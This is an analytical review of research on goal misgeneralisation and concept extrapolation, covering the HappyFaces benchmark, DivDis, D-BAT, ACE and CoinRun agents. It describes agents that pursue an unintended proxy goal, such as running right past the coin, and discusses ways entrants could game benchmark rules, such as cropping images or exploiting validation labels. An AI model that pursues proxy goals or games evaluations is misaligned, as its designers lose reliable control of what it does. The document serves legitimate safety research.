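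The chest X-ray task has a similar problem. To help DivDis separate a collapsed lung from the drain used to treat it, Lee and colleagues selected unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, so someone had to know which images contained one. Even then, for patients without a drain, the probability that the classifier ranked a sick patient above a healthy one rose only from 0.717 with ERM to 0.737 with DivDis.

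### The choice of network

The network matters about as much as the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT on Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object, using networks with different designs and pretraining. They used test labels to pick the better of the two classifiers from each run, so the results don't include errors in choosing between them. The second-best network scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best, and no network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy didn't reliably predict performance either, since the network that ranked third on ImageNet failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

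Daniels and colleagues used ResNet-50 in all their photograph experiments. Their results therefore don't show whether ACE is equally sensitive.

Benoit and colleagues tried training more classifiers with the second-best networks, since one of them could happen to learn the right feature. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with two to five classifiers, and DivDis's stayed between 48% and 52%. DivDis did worse with 64 heads.

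More heads can help if the data contain more features. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle or other object. All four blocks predicted the label perfectly in training. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%, and on clothing from 62.5% to 66.1%. On the hardest block, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%. Guessing would give 50%, and a network trained directly on that block reached 68.7%.

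Benoit and colleagues also showed that the best network depends on the unlabelled data. They divided the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into two classes and used these as the intended labels. They then made two spurious labellings of the same images, one that a simple fully connected network learns easily and one that suits ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50. The training set contained only images on which all three labellings agreed.

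In one unlabelled set, the intended labels were always the opposite of the simple network's preferred labelling and unrelated to ResNet-18's. D-BAT's accuracy was 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with ResNet-18. In another, Benoit and colleagues swapped the two spurious labellings, so that the intended labels were always the opposite of ResNet-18's preferred labelling and unrelated to the simple network's. Accuracy was then 55.4% with the simple network and 77.0% with ResNet-18, although the training images and their labels were the same.

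## HappyFaces: telling expression from written text

HappyFaces has the same complete correlation as Waterbirds-CC, but neither feature is treated as the wrong one to learn. Aligned AI released it in 2022 with the post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, and Stuart Armstrong is one of the post's four authors. Entrants must produce one classifier for the expression and one for the text. A human is then meant to choose between them, but that choice isn't scored.

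### The images and the rules

The benchmark has four sets of images:

- In the labelled set, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face has the word SAD.
- The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and text.
- The validation set contains the four combinations in equal numbers.
- The test set has a similar composition to the validation set, and Aligned AI kept it back.

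Entrants train on the labelled and unlabelled images, but may not use any information, explicit or implicit, about which combination an unlabelled image shows. The validation set weakens this rule because scoring both classifiers on it requires the true expression and text of every image. An entrant who used the validation score to choose settings would therefore get the same kind of help that group labels give on Waterbirds. A held-back test set doesn't correct for this, since it contains the combinations in similar proportions.

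Aligned AI places the task between Bayesian reasoning and ordinary machine learning. A Bayesian learner with a full prior would include both the expression rule and the text rule among its hypotheses before seeing any conflicting image. Ordinary training produces one classifier and does not use the conflicting images, because they have no labels. An algorithm for HappyFaces should form both hypotheses, but only once the unlabelled images make the difference between them relevant.

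In HappyFaces, the human's answer about one conflicting image is meant to show which classifier the designer wants. Provided both classifiers are good, this also determines the labels of all the other conflicting images. By contrast, a system that only notices that an image is unfamiliar and asks for its label mostly learns about that image.

### Why 75% is the floor

Aligned AI warns that an algorithm can be right 75% of the time by mostly random behaviour. Half the validation images follow the training pattern, and any classifier that fits the labelled data should get those right. If it guesses on the conflicting half, it gets about half of them right as well:

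score = ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

Using one good classifier for both tasks also gives an average of 75%. For example, an expression classifier scores 100% on expressions and 50% on text, because it gets the text wrong on every conflicting image.

The table shows the scores for several pairs, assuming each classifier is perfect on images that follow the training pattern. The "both" rule requires a smile and the word HAPPY, and the "either" rule requires at least one of them.

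| Scored on expression | Scored on text | Expression score | Text score | Average | Conflicting images on which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression rule | Expression rule | 100% | 50% | 75% | None |
| Guesses on conflicts | Guesses on conflicts | 75% | 75% | 75% | About half |
| "Both" | "Either" | 75% | 75% | 75% | All |
| Expression rule | "Both" | 100% | 75% | 87.5% | Half |
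| Expression rule | Text rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | All |

The "both" and "either" rules disagree on every conflicting image, as the correct pair does, but they score no better than guessing. ACE's even split between the two directions of disagreement would rule out this pair, because "either" always answers "happy" and "both" always answers "sad" on those images.

All five rows follow from one formula. For each classifier, d is the share of smiling SAD faces that it labels "happy", minus the share of unsmiling HAPPY faces that it labels "happy". The expression rule has d = 1, the text rule has d = −1, and "both", "either" and random guessing all have d = 0.

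average = 75% + 12.5% × (d₁ − d₂)

If the scorer matches the two classifiers to the two features in whichever way gives the higher average, d₁ − d₂ is never negative and the average can't fall below 75%. This minimum applies only to classifiers that have learned the labelled data. Two classifiers that guessed on every image would get 50%.

### The scores and the 2022 results

One of the two performance measures Aligned AI set is the lowest mix rate at which the expression and text classifiers both exceed 90%. Scores of 100% and 85% would fail, even though they average 92.5%.

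The other measure is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%. This is the area under the performance curve, normalised so that perfect performance gives 1:

AUC = (1 / 0.3) ∫ s(r) dr, for r from 0 to 0.3

Here s(r) is the performance at mix rate r. A method that stays at the 75% floor at every mix rate has an AUC of 0.75. A score of 1 is hardly realistic, because at a mix rate of zero the unlabelled images contain no conflicts, so there is no evidence that expression and text can differ.

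Aligned AI compared DivDis with its own method, "extrapolate", and a variant tuned for low mix rates. It had not yet published either version. It reported the state of the art as 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and an AUC of 0.903.

These results look less impressive when measured from the floor, because an accuracy of 92.5% covers only 70% of the distance from the floor to a perfect score, and an AUC of 0.903 covers 61%. If the classifiers labeled every ordinary image correctly, 92.5% accuracy means they labeled 85% of the conflicting images correctly. Only the conflicting images test whether the classifiers separated the features.

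That would still be good enough for the human's question to work most of the time. Suppose each classifier is right on 85% of the conflicting images and their errors are independent. They disagree when both are right (72.25% of conflicting images) or both are wrong (2.25%). If a person labels one random image on which they disagree, the answer picks the wanted classifier 97% of the time:

0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225) = 97%

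The chosen classifier would still misclassify 15% of the conflicting images, though, and the human's answer can't correct that.

The comparison with DivDis is narrow, because the AUC only covers mix rates up to 30% and DivDis works best at about 50%. Focusing on low mix rates is reasonable for a deployed system, since conflicting cases will probably be rare at first. But tuning a variant for low mix rates relies on a guess about how rare those cases will be.

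Aligned AI says that a method is more impressive the fewer conflicting images it needs, but the mix rate measures their share of the unlabelled set rather than their number. A 10% mix rate means 20 conflicting images in a set of 200 and 1,000 in a set of 10,000. Results are comparable only if the unlabelled sets are the same size.

ACE, which Armstrong helped develop, was probably developed from "extrapolate". But Daniels and colleagues did not include HappyFaces in their comparison, so their results neither confirm nor improve on the 2022 figures.

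### The 2023 hackathon

A commenter on Aligned AI's post wanted to use the benchmark for a hackathon but found the rules too complicated, because entrants have to train separate networks for each mix rate. The commenter suggested a single target, such as beating 92% at a mix rate of 10%. Aligned AI instead proposed two challenges, one at a mix rate of 10% and one at 50%.

EffiSciences said in its announcement that HappyFaces inspired its competition *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity*, which began in January 2023 on the French platform Challenge Data. But the competition used different images, only the 50% mix rate and a different score, so its results can't count as HappyFaces records.

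The main dataset, human_age, consists of CelebA photographs with the word "old" or "young" written on them. In the 20,000 labelled images, the word always matches the person's age. The roughly 70,000 unlabelled images contain the four combinations of word and age in equal proportions, so the word contradicts the age in about 35,000 of them. Entrants submitted one set of labels, which was scored on how accurately it classified age, so labelling by the text alone would get 50%.

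EffiSciences reports that DivDis reached 64% accuracy after training on a subset of human_age. If DivDis classified all the ordinary images correctly, it got only 28% of the conflicting ones right, so it mostly followed the text. This is a poor result because a 50% mix rate suits DivDis. On an easier practice dataset with hair colour in place of age, DivDis reached 97%.

The hackathon did include a form of disambiguation, because EffiSciences let entrants submit several solutions to the leaderboard to test different hypotheses. A perfect classifier would score 100% if it used the age rule, 50% if it used the text rule, and 75% if it combined the two with "and" or "or". An entrant could therefore learn much more from one submission than from a human's answer about one image, because the score depended on the true ages in about 70,000 images.

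Franck Zibi came first in the competition. The platform fixed the list of winners at the end of 2023 but kept running the challenges and updating the leaderboards, according to Challenge Data's *Challenges of the 2023 season* (2023).

### Is it a clustering problem?

A commenter named Koen doubted that the benchmark tests what Aligned AI says it does. He thought the general definition of concept extrapolation sounded like robustness to distributional change, a problem described in the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which also considers systems that detect unfamiliar inputs and ask for supervision. But the HappyFaces task reminded him more of unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm sorts unlabelled data into groups.

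He described a simple way to solve it:

1. Sort the unlabelled images into four clusters.
2. Use the labelled images to find the two clusters that follow the training pattern. Call the "happy" one A and the "sad" one B.
3. Call the other two clusters C and D.
4. Build one classifier that labels A and C "happy" and B and D "sad".
5. Build another that labels A and D "happy" and B and C "sad".

If C contains the smiling faces marked SAD, the classifier from step 4 recognises expressions and the one from step 5 recognises text. If C contains the unsmiling faces marked HAPPY, the classifier from step 4 recognises text and the one from step 5 recognises expressions. In both cases, the algorithm does not need a definition of a smile or a word.

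Koen did not expect this version to win, because the clustering step doesn't use what the labelled images show about A and B. He suggested semi-supervised clustering, which uses some labelled examples to guide the grouping. Low mix rates would also make the clustering less reliable. With 1,000 images and a 10% mix rate, A and B might contain 450 images each and C and D only 50 each, so an algorithm set to find four clusters could easily split the faces by hair or gender instead.

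The objection describes the task convincingly. The recipe works only because someone has told the algorithm to expect four groups and to combine them into two classifiers that disagree about both C and D. "Both" and "either" fit the same four clusters, but steps 4 and 5 leave them out. Whoever wrote the recipe chose to exclude them, and nothing in the images supports that choice.

It is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the benchmark. Working out which features vary separately in new data is part of concept extrapolation, and clustering may be a sensible way to do it. Koen also made the useful point that if his general clustering method does badly, that may be a sign that a system needs more than two classifiers to prepare for every way its concept could split.

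### Cropping the picture

Another question in the thread was how to stop entrants from cropping the images. An entrant could train one classifier on the upper part, which shows the face, and another on the lower part, which shows the text. The labelled set would be enough for this, since its labels are correct for both parts. Because the method wouldn't use the unlabelled images, it could do equally well at every mix rate, including zero. It could beat both 2022 records without solving the intended problem.

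Aligned AI replied that it would ask people not to cheat in that way, because cropping uses the entrant's own implicit knowledge of what the features are. This rule is fair but hard to define precisely. Image training often includes random crops, and some of these would cut off the text by accident.

EffiSciences ran into the same difficulty. Its rules banned hand labelling and outside datasets, and allowed pretrained models only if they came from ImageNet. A commenter on its announcement asked about looking through such a model's internal activations, selecting those that seem relevant to faces but not to text, and training a classifier on them. This procedure lets a person choose the feature without labelling any images by hand.

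Koen accepted that using implicit knowledge is cheating on a benchmark meant to test general abilities. But he said that if he were buying an alignment solution from a company, he would prefer one that included a lot of knowledge about the problem. He argued that using such knowledge is expected in safety engineering.

Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know the product. It said HappyFaces looks like a training set but was intended as a toy model of monitoring, in which a deployed system encounters new data, its features splinter, and a tool automatically detects and corrects this. Engineers would use the tool on top of a model they had trained and were monitoring themselves. Koen called this a good way to frame it.

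This answer explains why cropping is banned. Engineers who already knew that expression and text could conflict would not need a tool to discover it. But a monitoring tool has to do more than the benchmark requires. It must detect that something has changed and determine how many features are involved, whereas HappyFaces entrants know in advance that there are conflicting images and that two classifiers are required.

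### Two features that anyone can see

Knowing the number of features is a large advantage. Suppose every image also had a coloured frame, blue for the "happy" label and red for the "sad" one. Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, and the labelled images cover only two of them, so 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit the training data. An algorithm with two classifiers might learn the text and the frame. If the frame colour varied independently of the expression in the validation set, the frame classifier would score 50% on expressions. The average would then be 75%, which is the floor, even though the algorithm had separated two real features.

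*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* describes real images with several shortcuts, including ImageNet photographs, labelled faces and chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients. Its UrbanCars dataset adds two spurious cues, the background and an object that appears with the car. HappyFaces has no comparable third feature among its named targets. Lee and colleagues showed, in a test with four heads, that adding classifiers is not a reliable solution.

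The two features are also unusually clear. The text is one of two fixed words in large letters, and people can usually tell at a glance whether someone is smiling. A human can therefore answer the final question easily, while harder cases may require deliberation. This probably helps the algorithm too, because images with different words should fall into well-separated groups.

One commenter suggested filtering Waterbirds to make its correlation perfect, which would give a dataset as challenging as HappyFaces but more natural. Lee and colleagues built this version, Waterbirds-CC. It is more natural because birds are correlated with their habitats in the real world, whereas photos of smiling people don't usually have the word HAPPY written on them. It is harder to say whether it is equally challenging, because the usual scores for the two datasets measure different things.

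The hackathon offers better evidence of how much the choice of features matters. Both of its datasets combined faces with text, and DivDis, the baseline for both, had an accuracy of 97% with hair colour but 64% with age. The comparison is not exact, since DivDis trained on only a subset of the age images. Still, the 33-point gap suggests that a score of 92.5% on smiles and printed words is weak evidence of how a method would perform on features that are harder to recognise, even in the same kind of picture.

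## CoinRun: reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over gaps, avoids monsters and collects a coin. It extends the problem of two matching features from image classifiers to agents, which choose actions instead of labels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) used it to show that an agent can keep its skills in new levels but still head for the wrong place.

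### The game and the moved coin

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. It sees only the pixels on the screen. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin, which also ends the level. In training, the coin always lies at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so that memorising a few routes would not work. At test time they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

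The coin is the intended feature, and the right end of the level is the spurious one. The two are completely correlated, as on Waterbirds-CC. The reward is correct throughout, since the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin and rewarded only that.

In the test levels, the agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, still clearing gaps and dodging monsters. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals like this when they are simpler than the intended goal or guide the agent more often. In training levels, moving right is useful at nearly every moment, while the coin matters only at the end.

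### Wrong goal or lost skill

An agent can also fail in a new level because it gets stuck or dies. To separate this from goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ, which is its sequence of positions and actions. One explanation is that an "agent" was trying to maximise some reward R. The other is that a "device" was following some fixed rule d with no aim. Each explanation averages over many possible rewards or rules:

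p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The η terms are the prior probabilities of each reward and each rule. A policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its test paths. The same model gives a probability for each goal the policy might be pursuing:

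η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities on a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means a more probable path.

| Behaviour on the grid | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
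| Wanders unless it meets its old route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The definition classifies all three correctly, and low reward distinguishes the second row from the first. This only checks that the definition works as intended, because the paths came from scripts and not from trained networks. The calculation is intractable in a game as complex as CoinRun, where people diagnose the agent by watching it and describing what it does.

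Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define the failure without assuming reinforcement learning. The model's test behaviour must fit an unintended goal rather than the intended one, and the model must be capable of achieving the intended goal. They provisionally call a model capable of a task if it could become good at it with little tuning compared with learning it from scratch. An agent that could not learn to go for moved coins without starting over would meet the first definition but not this one.

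### Why collecting the coin is a weak measure

An agent running right often touches the coin by accident. In Shah and colleagues' version of the game, the coin drops until it lands on something solid, so it often lies on a surface the agent walks along anyway. The agent misses the coin mainly by jumping over it.

These accidents seem to be very common. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* charts 2026 results from Czempin and colleagues, who used levels with moved coins to test agents that can ask for help. The chart also shows an agent without help, and its reward scale runs only from about 8 to 10. Since a coin is worth 10, that agent must have collected the coin in roughly 80% of levels or more, although Plaut describes it as ignoring the coin. Whether its test reward counts as "low" under the formal definition therefore depends on what it is compared with.

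Suppose a coin-seeking agent collects 95% of moved coins and an agent that only runs right collects 80%. Each collected coin shifts the odds towards coin-seeking by 95/80, or about 1.2 to 1, and ten in a row would shift them by less than 6 to 1. A missed coin is more informative than a collected one, because it shifts the odds by 4 to 1 towards running right.

Making the coin invisible shows how many coins an agent collects by accident. Shah and colleagues found that their agent's average reward was nearly the same with visible and invisible coins, which suggests that it never aimed for them. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that even when the coin had always been at the end in training, their agent missed it slightly less often than a policy that treated it as invisible, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat. The two experiments used different training algorithms, and only Shah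 and colleagues' network had a memory, so either difference could explain why the results differ.

### Moving some of the coins in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which they placed a share of the coins at random. They counted a test level as goal misgeneralisation if the agent missed the coin and reached the end. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made this far less common, and larger shares reduced it further. That 2% would be about 2,000 levels if they used their usual 100,000.

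This is a smaller share of exceptions than the 5% in Waterbirds, which often fails to stop ordinary training from relying on the background. One possible reason is that an agent's failures produce more training data. A CoinRun level ends when the agent collects the coin, or otherwise after 1,000 time steps if it survives. Suppose a successful run takes 100 steps and the agent misses every moved coin. The 2% of changed levels would then take up 17% of all time steps:

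(2 × 1,000) / (2 × 1,000 + 98 × 100) = 17%

Shah and colleagues varied the position of the coin instead of the share of changed levels. They trained agents with ten random seeds and tested them on 1,000 episodes. When the coins lay anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agents could find coins anywhere in the test levels. Small but very common changes in the coin's position worked, as did the rare changes in the 2% experiment, which could be large.

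Slightly varying an object's position during training does not always stop an agent from relying on location. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

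CoinRun may be easier in this respect because the agent starts at the far left, so nearly every coin is to its right. A policy that runs right and adjusts its jumps when a coin appears would do well in all these tests, but it might not turn back for a coin behind it.

### Behaviour that separates the goals

"The end of the level" could mean that the agent is heading for the wall or simply moving right. The table shows the behavior expected under each goal.

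| Test | Collect the coin | Reach the end wall | Keep moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Collects it | Collects it | Collects it |
| Coin on the usual route | Collects it | Usually collects it by accident | Usually collects it by accident |
| Coin off the usual route | Makes a detour | Passes it | Passes it |
| Invisible coin | Collects fewer coins | No change | No change |
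| End wall that the agent can pass through, after a missed coin | Turns back | Stays at the wall | Goes through the wall |

Langosco and colleagues ran the last test and found that in all 114 cases where the agent reached the permeable wall, it went through and kept moving right. With that many cases, the true rate is very probably above 97%, so "move right" describes this agent better than "reach the wall".

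The network also contains a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, but the agent kept going, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

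Langosco and colleagues also mapped the pixels that most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin occasionally stood out too, and they acknowledge that the coin might still affect the estimate somewhat.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Randomly moved coins help only if the designer includes enough of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training objective that should work even when such levels are rare. Ordinary training maximises the average return, while the alternative minimises the largest regret on any level. Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own:

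ordinary training: max_π E[ V(π, level) ]

minimax regret: min_π max_level [ V*(level) − V(π, level) ]

V(π, level) is the expected return of policy π on a level, and V* is the best return any policy could get there. If an agent misses the coin in one level out of 1,000 and collects it in all the others, its average return falls only from 10 to 9.99. But its maximum regret is 10, so under the new objective the agent counts as a complete failure.

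The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the maximum regret. In grid-world experiments, methods that chose training levels by regret were more robust than choosing levels at random, although they did not always find a policy that minimised the maximum regret. The result has not been shown on CoinRun. The method also needs a generator that can make levels where the coin is not at the right end, and a correct reward in those levels. If every level it can generate has the coin at the end, running right has no regret.

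### Agents that ask for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, left the original training unchanged and let the agent ask for help in the test levels. The helper was a second agent they had trained on levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent asked, the helper chose that agent's next action.

They began with five rules based on uncertainty. Under one rule, for example, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, which they set using the original training levels. In 1,000 test levels, the agent did better with each of the five rules than with no help. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin.

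Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which learns what normal inputs look like and flags unusual ones. They applied it to either the screen image or the network's internal features. Both versions did better than the uncertainty rules, but neither clearly beat an agent that asked with a fixed probability at every time step.

Czempin and colleagues continued this work but changed how control is handed over, so that once the agent asks for help, the helper plays the rest of the level. Plaut reports that the two best methods were the threshold on the most likely action and a "heuristic" that asks with a fixed probability at each time step. More sophisticated detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level. The heuristic is essentially the same as the random baseline from 2024.

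It works because levels in which the agent has missed the coin last longer. With a probability q of asking at each step, the chance that the agent has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t

If q is 0.2%, this probability is 18% after 100 steps and 86% after 1,000. The agent therefore usually finishes an easy level alone and gets help when it is stuck at the wall. Plaut points out that this method works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and suggests a version in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent, which would make asking for help after the mistake useless.

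*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take it back. The 19 environments included games from Procgen, the suite that includes CoinRun. The agents never interacted with the expert during training. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policies. Even choosing among the methods required knowing how well the agent did on the test tasks without help.

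All of these methods use information that the original training levels do not contain. So does ACE. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that ACE learned the correct goal after further training on unrewarded test levels.

| Method | Extra information |
|---|---|
| Moving some coins in training | Rewarded levels in which the coin and the right end differ |
| Choosing levels by regret | A generator that can produce such levels, with correct rewards |
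| Asking when uncertain, or at random | A helper in the test levels who knows the goal |
| ACE | Test levels without rewards |

### Whether the network recognises the coin

To find out how well asking for help could work, Trinh and colleagues also trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did much better than the earlier methods, and better than the helper playing alone. The policy that received the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received the original agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where the helper could choose the right jump.

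Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the original network does not represent the coin at all. This is plausible because the coin always appeared beside the end wall in training, so it added no useful information. But the evidence is indirect. The second policy might have ignored a weak coin signal because ledges were a good enough guide, and its inputs came from only one late layer of the network. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from each layer would be a more direct test.

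The answer affects whether CoinRun meets Shah and colleagues' definition. An agent that can't detect the coin may still learn to do so quickly, since it already knows how to run and jump. The 2% experiment does not settle this because those agents saw moved coins from the start of training. A better test would train a finished agent briefly on levels with moved coins and compare it with a new agent given the same levels.

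### What behaviour reveals about a goal

Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, without requiring the goal to exist inside the network. Plaut likewise argues that goals matter because they predict behaviour, and that an agent's "true internal goal" cannot be observed directly and may not even be a coherent idea. On this view, "move right" describes the CoinRun agent well because it correctly predicts what happens at a permeable wall. The description does not imply that the network contains a plan or a wish to go right.

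Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of prediction more systematically in mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some of them on two different objects in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 pairs and 100 episodes per pair. They modelled these choices by giving every object a score:

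P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score_B − score_A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between most of these objects during training. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, so an agent's goal cannot always be inferred from its latest reward alone.

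It is harder to predict which feature an agent will prefer. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite when they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

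## The claim that CoinRun was solved

In 2023, Aligned AI announced that ACE had overcome the failure that Langosco and colleagues found in CoinRun. The evidence is one experiment, which Stuart Armstrong and four co-authors describe in a short paper, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. Their agent had been rewarded only for coins at the right end of a level. It learned to go after coins elsewhere without any reward in the new levels, but it still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

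### How the experiment worked

ACE treats detecting the reward as an image classification problem. Each input combines the last two screen images, which together show how the agent is moving, with a grey bar whose shade represents the agent's latest action. The training levels provide the labels, "reward" or "no reward". These labels are consistent with a reward for reaching the coin and with a reward for reaching the right end of the level.

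The experiment had six steps:

1. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent with the true reward on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, as Langosco and colleagues had done.
2. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mainly by moving right. It saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level and got no rewards.
3. ACE compared these images with the labelled ones and produced two candidate reward functions. R₀ corresponded to reaching the right end, and R₁ to getting the coin.
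4. A person saw two pictures, one typical of a high score under each candidate, and picked the one that matched the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using R₁ as its reward.
6. Armstrong and colleagues tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins.

The second step produced at most 2,500 sets of images. An agent can collect only one coin per level, so no more than 50 of these sets (2%) can show it collecting a coin. Images of the agent at the right end without the coin would add to the conflicting cases. Even so, the mix rate was probably low, and ACE is better suited to low mix rates than DivDis or D-BAT.

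### The scores and the "four-fold" improvement

The simplest policy in the comparison is untrained and chooses at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. Armstrong and colleagues use it as their baseline because it shows how many coins an agent can collect by accident.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over the baseline | Coins in 50,000 levels |
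|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves right (baseline) | 55.50% | – | 27,750 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points | 29,565 |
| ACE, averaging both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points | 32,710 |
| ACE, told which candidate is right | 71.70% | 16.20 points | 35,850 |

The paper describes the last result as a "more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent". This compares the gains over the baseline:

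16.20 / 3.63 = 4.5

The ACE agent collected 21% more coins than the standard agent, not four times as many. It reduced the share of missed coins by about three tenths, from 40.87% to 28.30%.

The ratio also depends heavily on the baseline. If the simple policy had collected 50% of the coins, the same results would have given a 2.4-fold improvement, and at 58%, a twelve-fold one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent beats the baseline only because it is better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In that case, its 3.63-point lead has nothing to do with seeking the coin, and it makes little sense to divide by it. The 12.57-point difference between ACE and the standard agent is more useful.

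### The human's answer

The agent that averages both candidates, which the paper calls "prudent", needs no human answer. Its reward is

R_prudent = ½ R₀ + ½ R₁

The averaging agent gets half its reward for getting the coin and half for reaching the right end of the level, so it tries to do both. It beat the standard agent by 6.29 points, and the human's choice added another 6.28, so about half of ACE's improvement over the standard agent came without human help after training. Averaging works here partly because an agent can often pursue both goals in the same level. It would be less useful if getting the coin made it impossible to reach the end.

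The abstract says that ACE uses "no new reward information in the new environment". This is fair for the prudent agent. For the agent that scored 71.70%, it is true only in that the game gave no rewards, because a person chose the correct reward function and so provided information about the reward. The paper states openly that a person makes this choice, and a footnote says that the agent will eventually be able to make it itself, but leaves this to later work.

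One bit is very little information, far less than Langosco and colleagues supplied by moving some of the coins in training. It is enough only because ACE has already reduced a huge number of possible rewards to two. The person choosing must also be able to tell from the pictures what each candidate rewards. A picture of the agent touching a coin in the middle of a level would fit both a reward for coins and a reward for touching any small yellow object, so the person could not tell which it was.

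Armstrong and colleagues do not report how accurately R₀ and R₁ match the two intended rewards. The best evidence of a match is how the ACE agent behaved after training on R₁. In one level, where both agents end up to the right of the coin, the standard agent keeps jumping against the end wall, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stays on the left, away from some monsters, while the ACE agent jumps straight to a coin near them. Turning back is particularly good evidence, because an agent that had learned only to go right would have no reason to do it.

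So the experiment supports a substantial claim, but a narrower one than "solved". Using labels that fitted both goals, plus 50 unrewarded levels, ACE found two candidate rewards. One was close enough to the intended reward to change the agent's behaviour in the right direction.

The test levels may have given the agent a hint about the reward. If they ended when the agent reached the coin, as they do in the original game, the ending would suggest that the coin was important. Armstrong and colleagues say that the agent got no reward information "either explicitly or implicitly" while exploring, but they don't say whether reaching the coin ended the level.

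The experiment also helps show whether the agent meets Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires that it could learn the intended task with little tuning. The final training stage lasted 100,000 steps, or 0.05% of the original 200 million. If that stage started from the trained agent, as the paper implies, the agent could learn to seek moved coins fairly quickly, at least some of the time.

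### The missing ceiling

The ACE agent missed the coin in 14,150 of the 50,000 levels. It may have run past the coin in some of these levels and died or got stuck on the way to it in others. The paper does not separate these cases, although only running past the coin is a failure to pursue the right goal.

Langosco and colleagues did separate them. Armstrong and colleagues note that their own scores are quite different from those in the earlier study. They add that one of its authors confirmed the difference in baseline and considered the new scoring method reasonable.

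To interpret 71.70%, one would need the score of an agent trained with the true reward on levels with moved coins, which would show how many coins a competent agent can get when it has the right goal. The table lists three possible values for this score and, for each, the share of the gap between it and the standard agent's score that ACE would have closed.

| Coins collected by an agent trained with the true reward | Share of the gap that ACE closed |
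|---|---|
| 75% | 79% |
| 85% | 49% |
| 95% | 35% |

Calling CoinRun "solved" would be somewhat exaggerated if the ceiling were 75%, but if it were 95%, most of the problem would remain.

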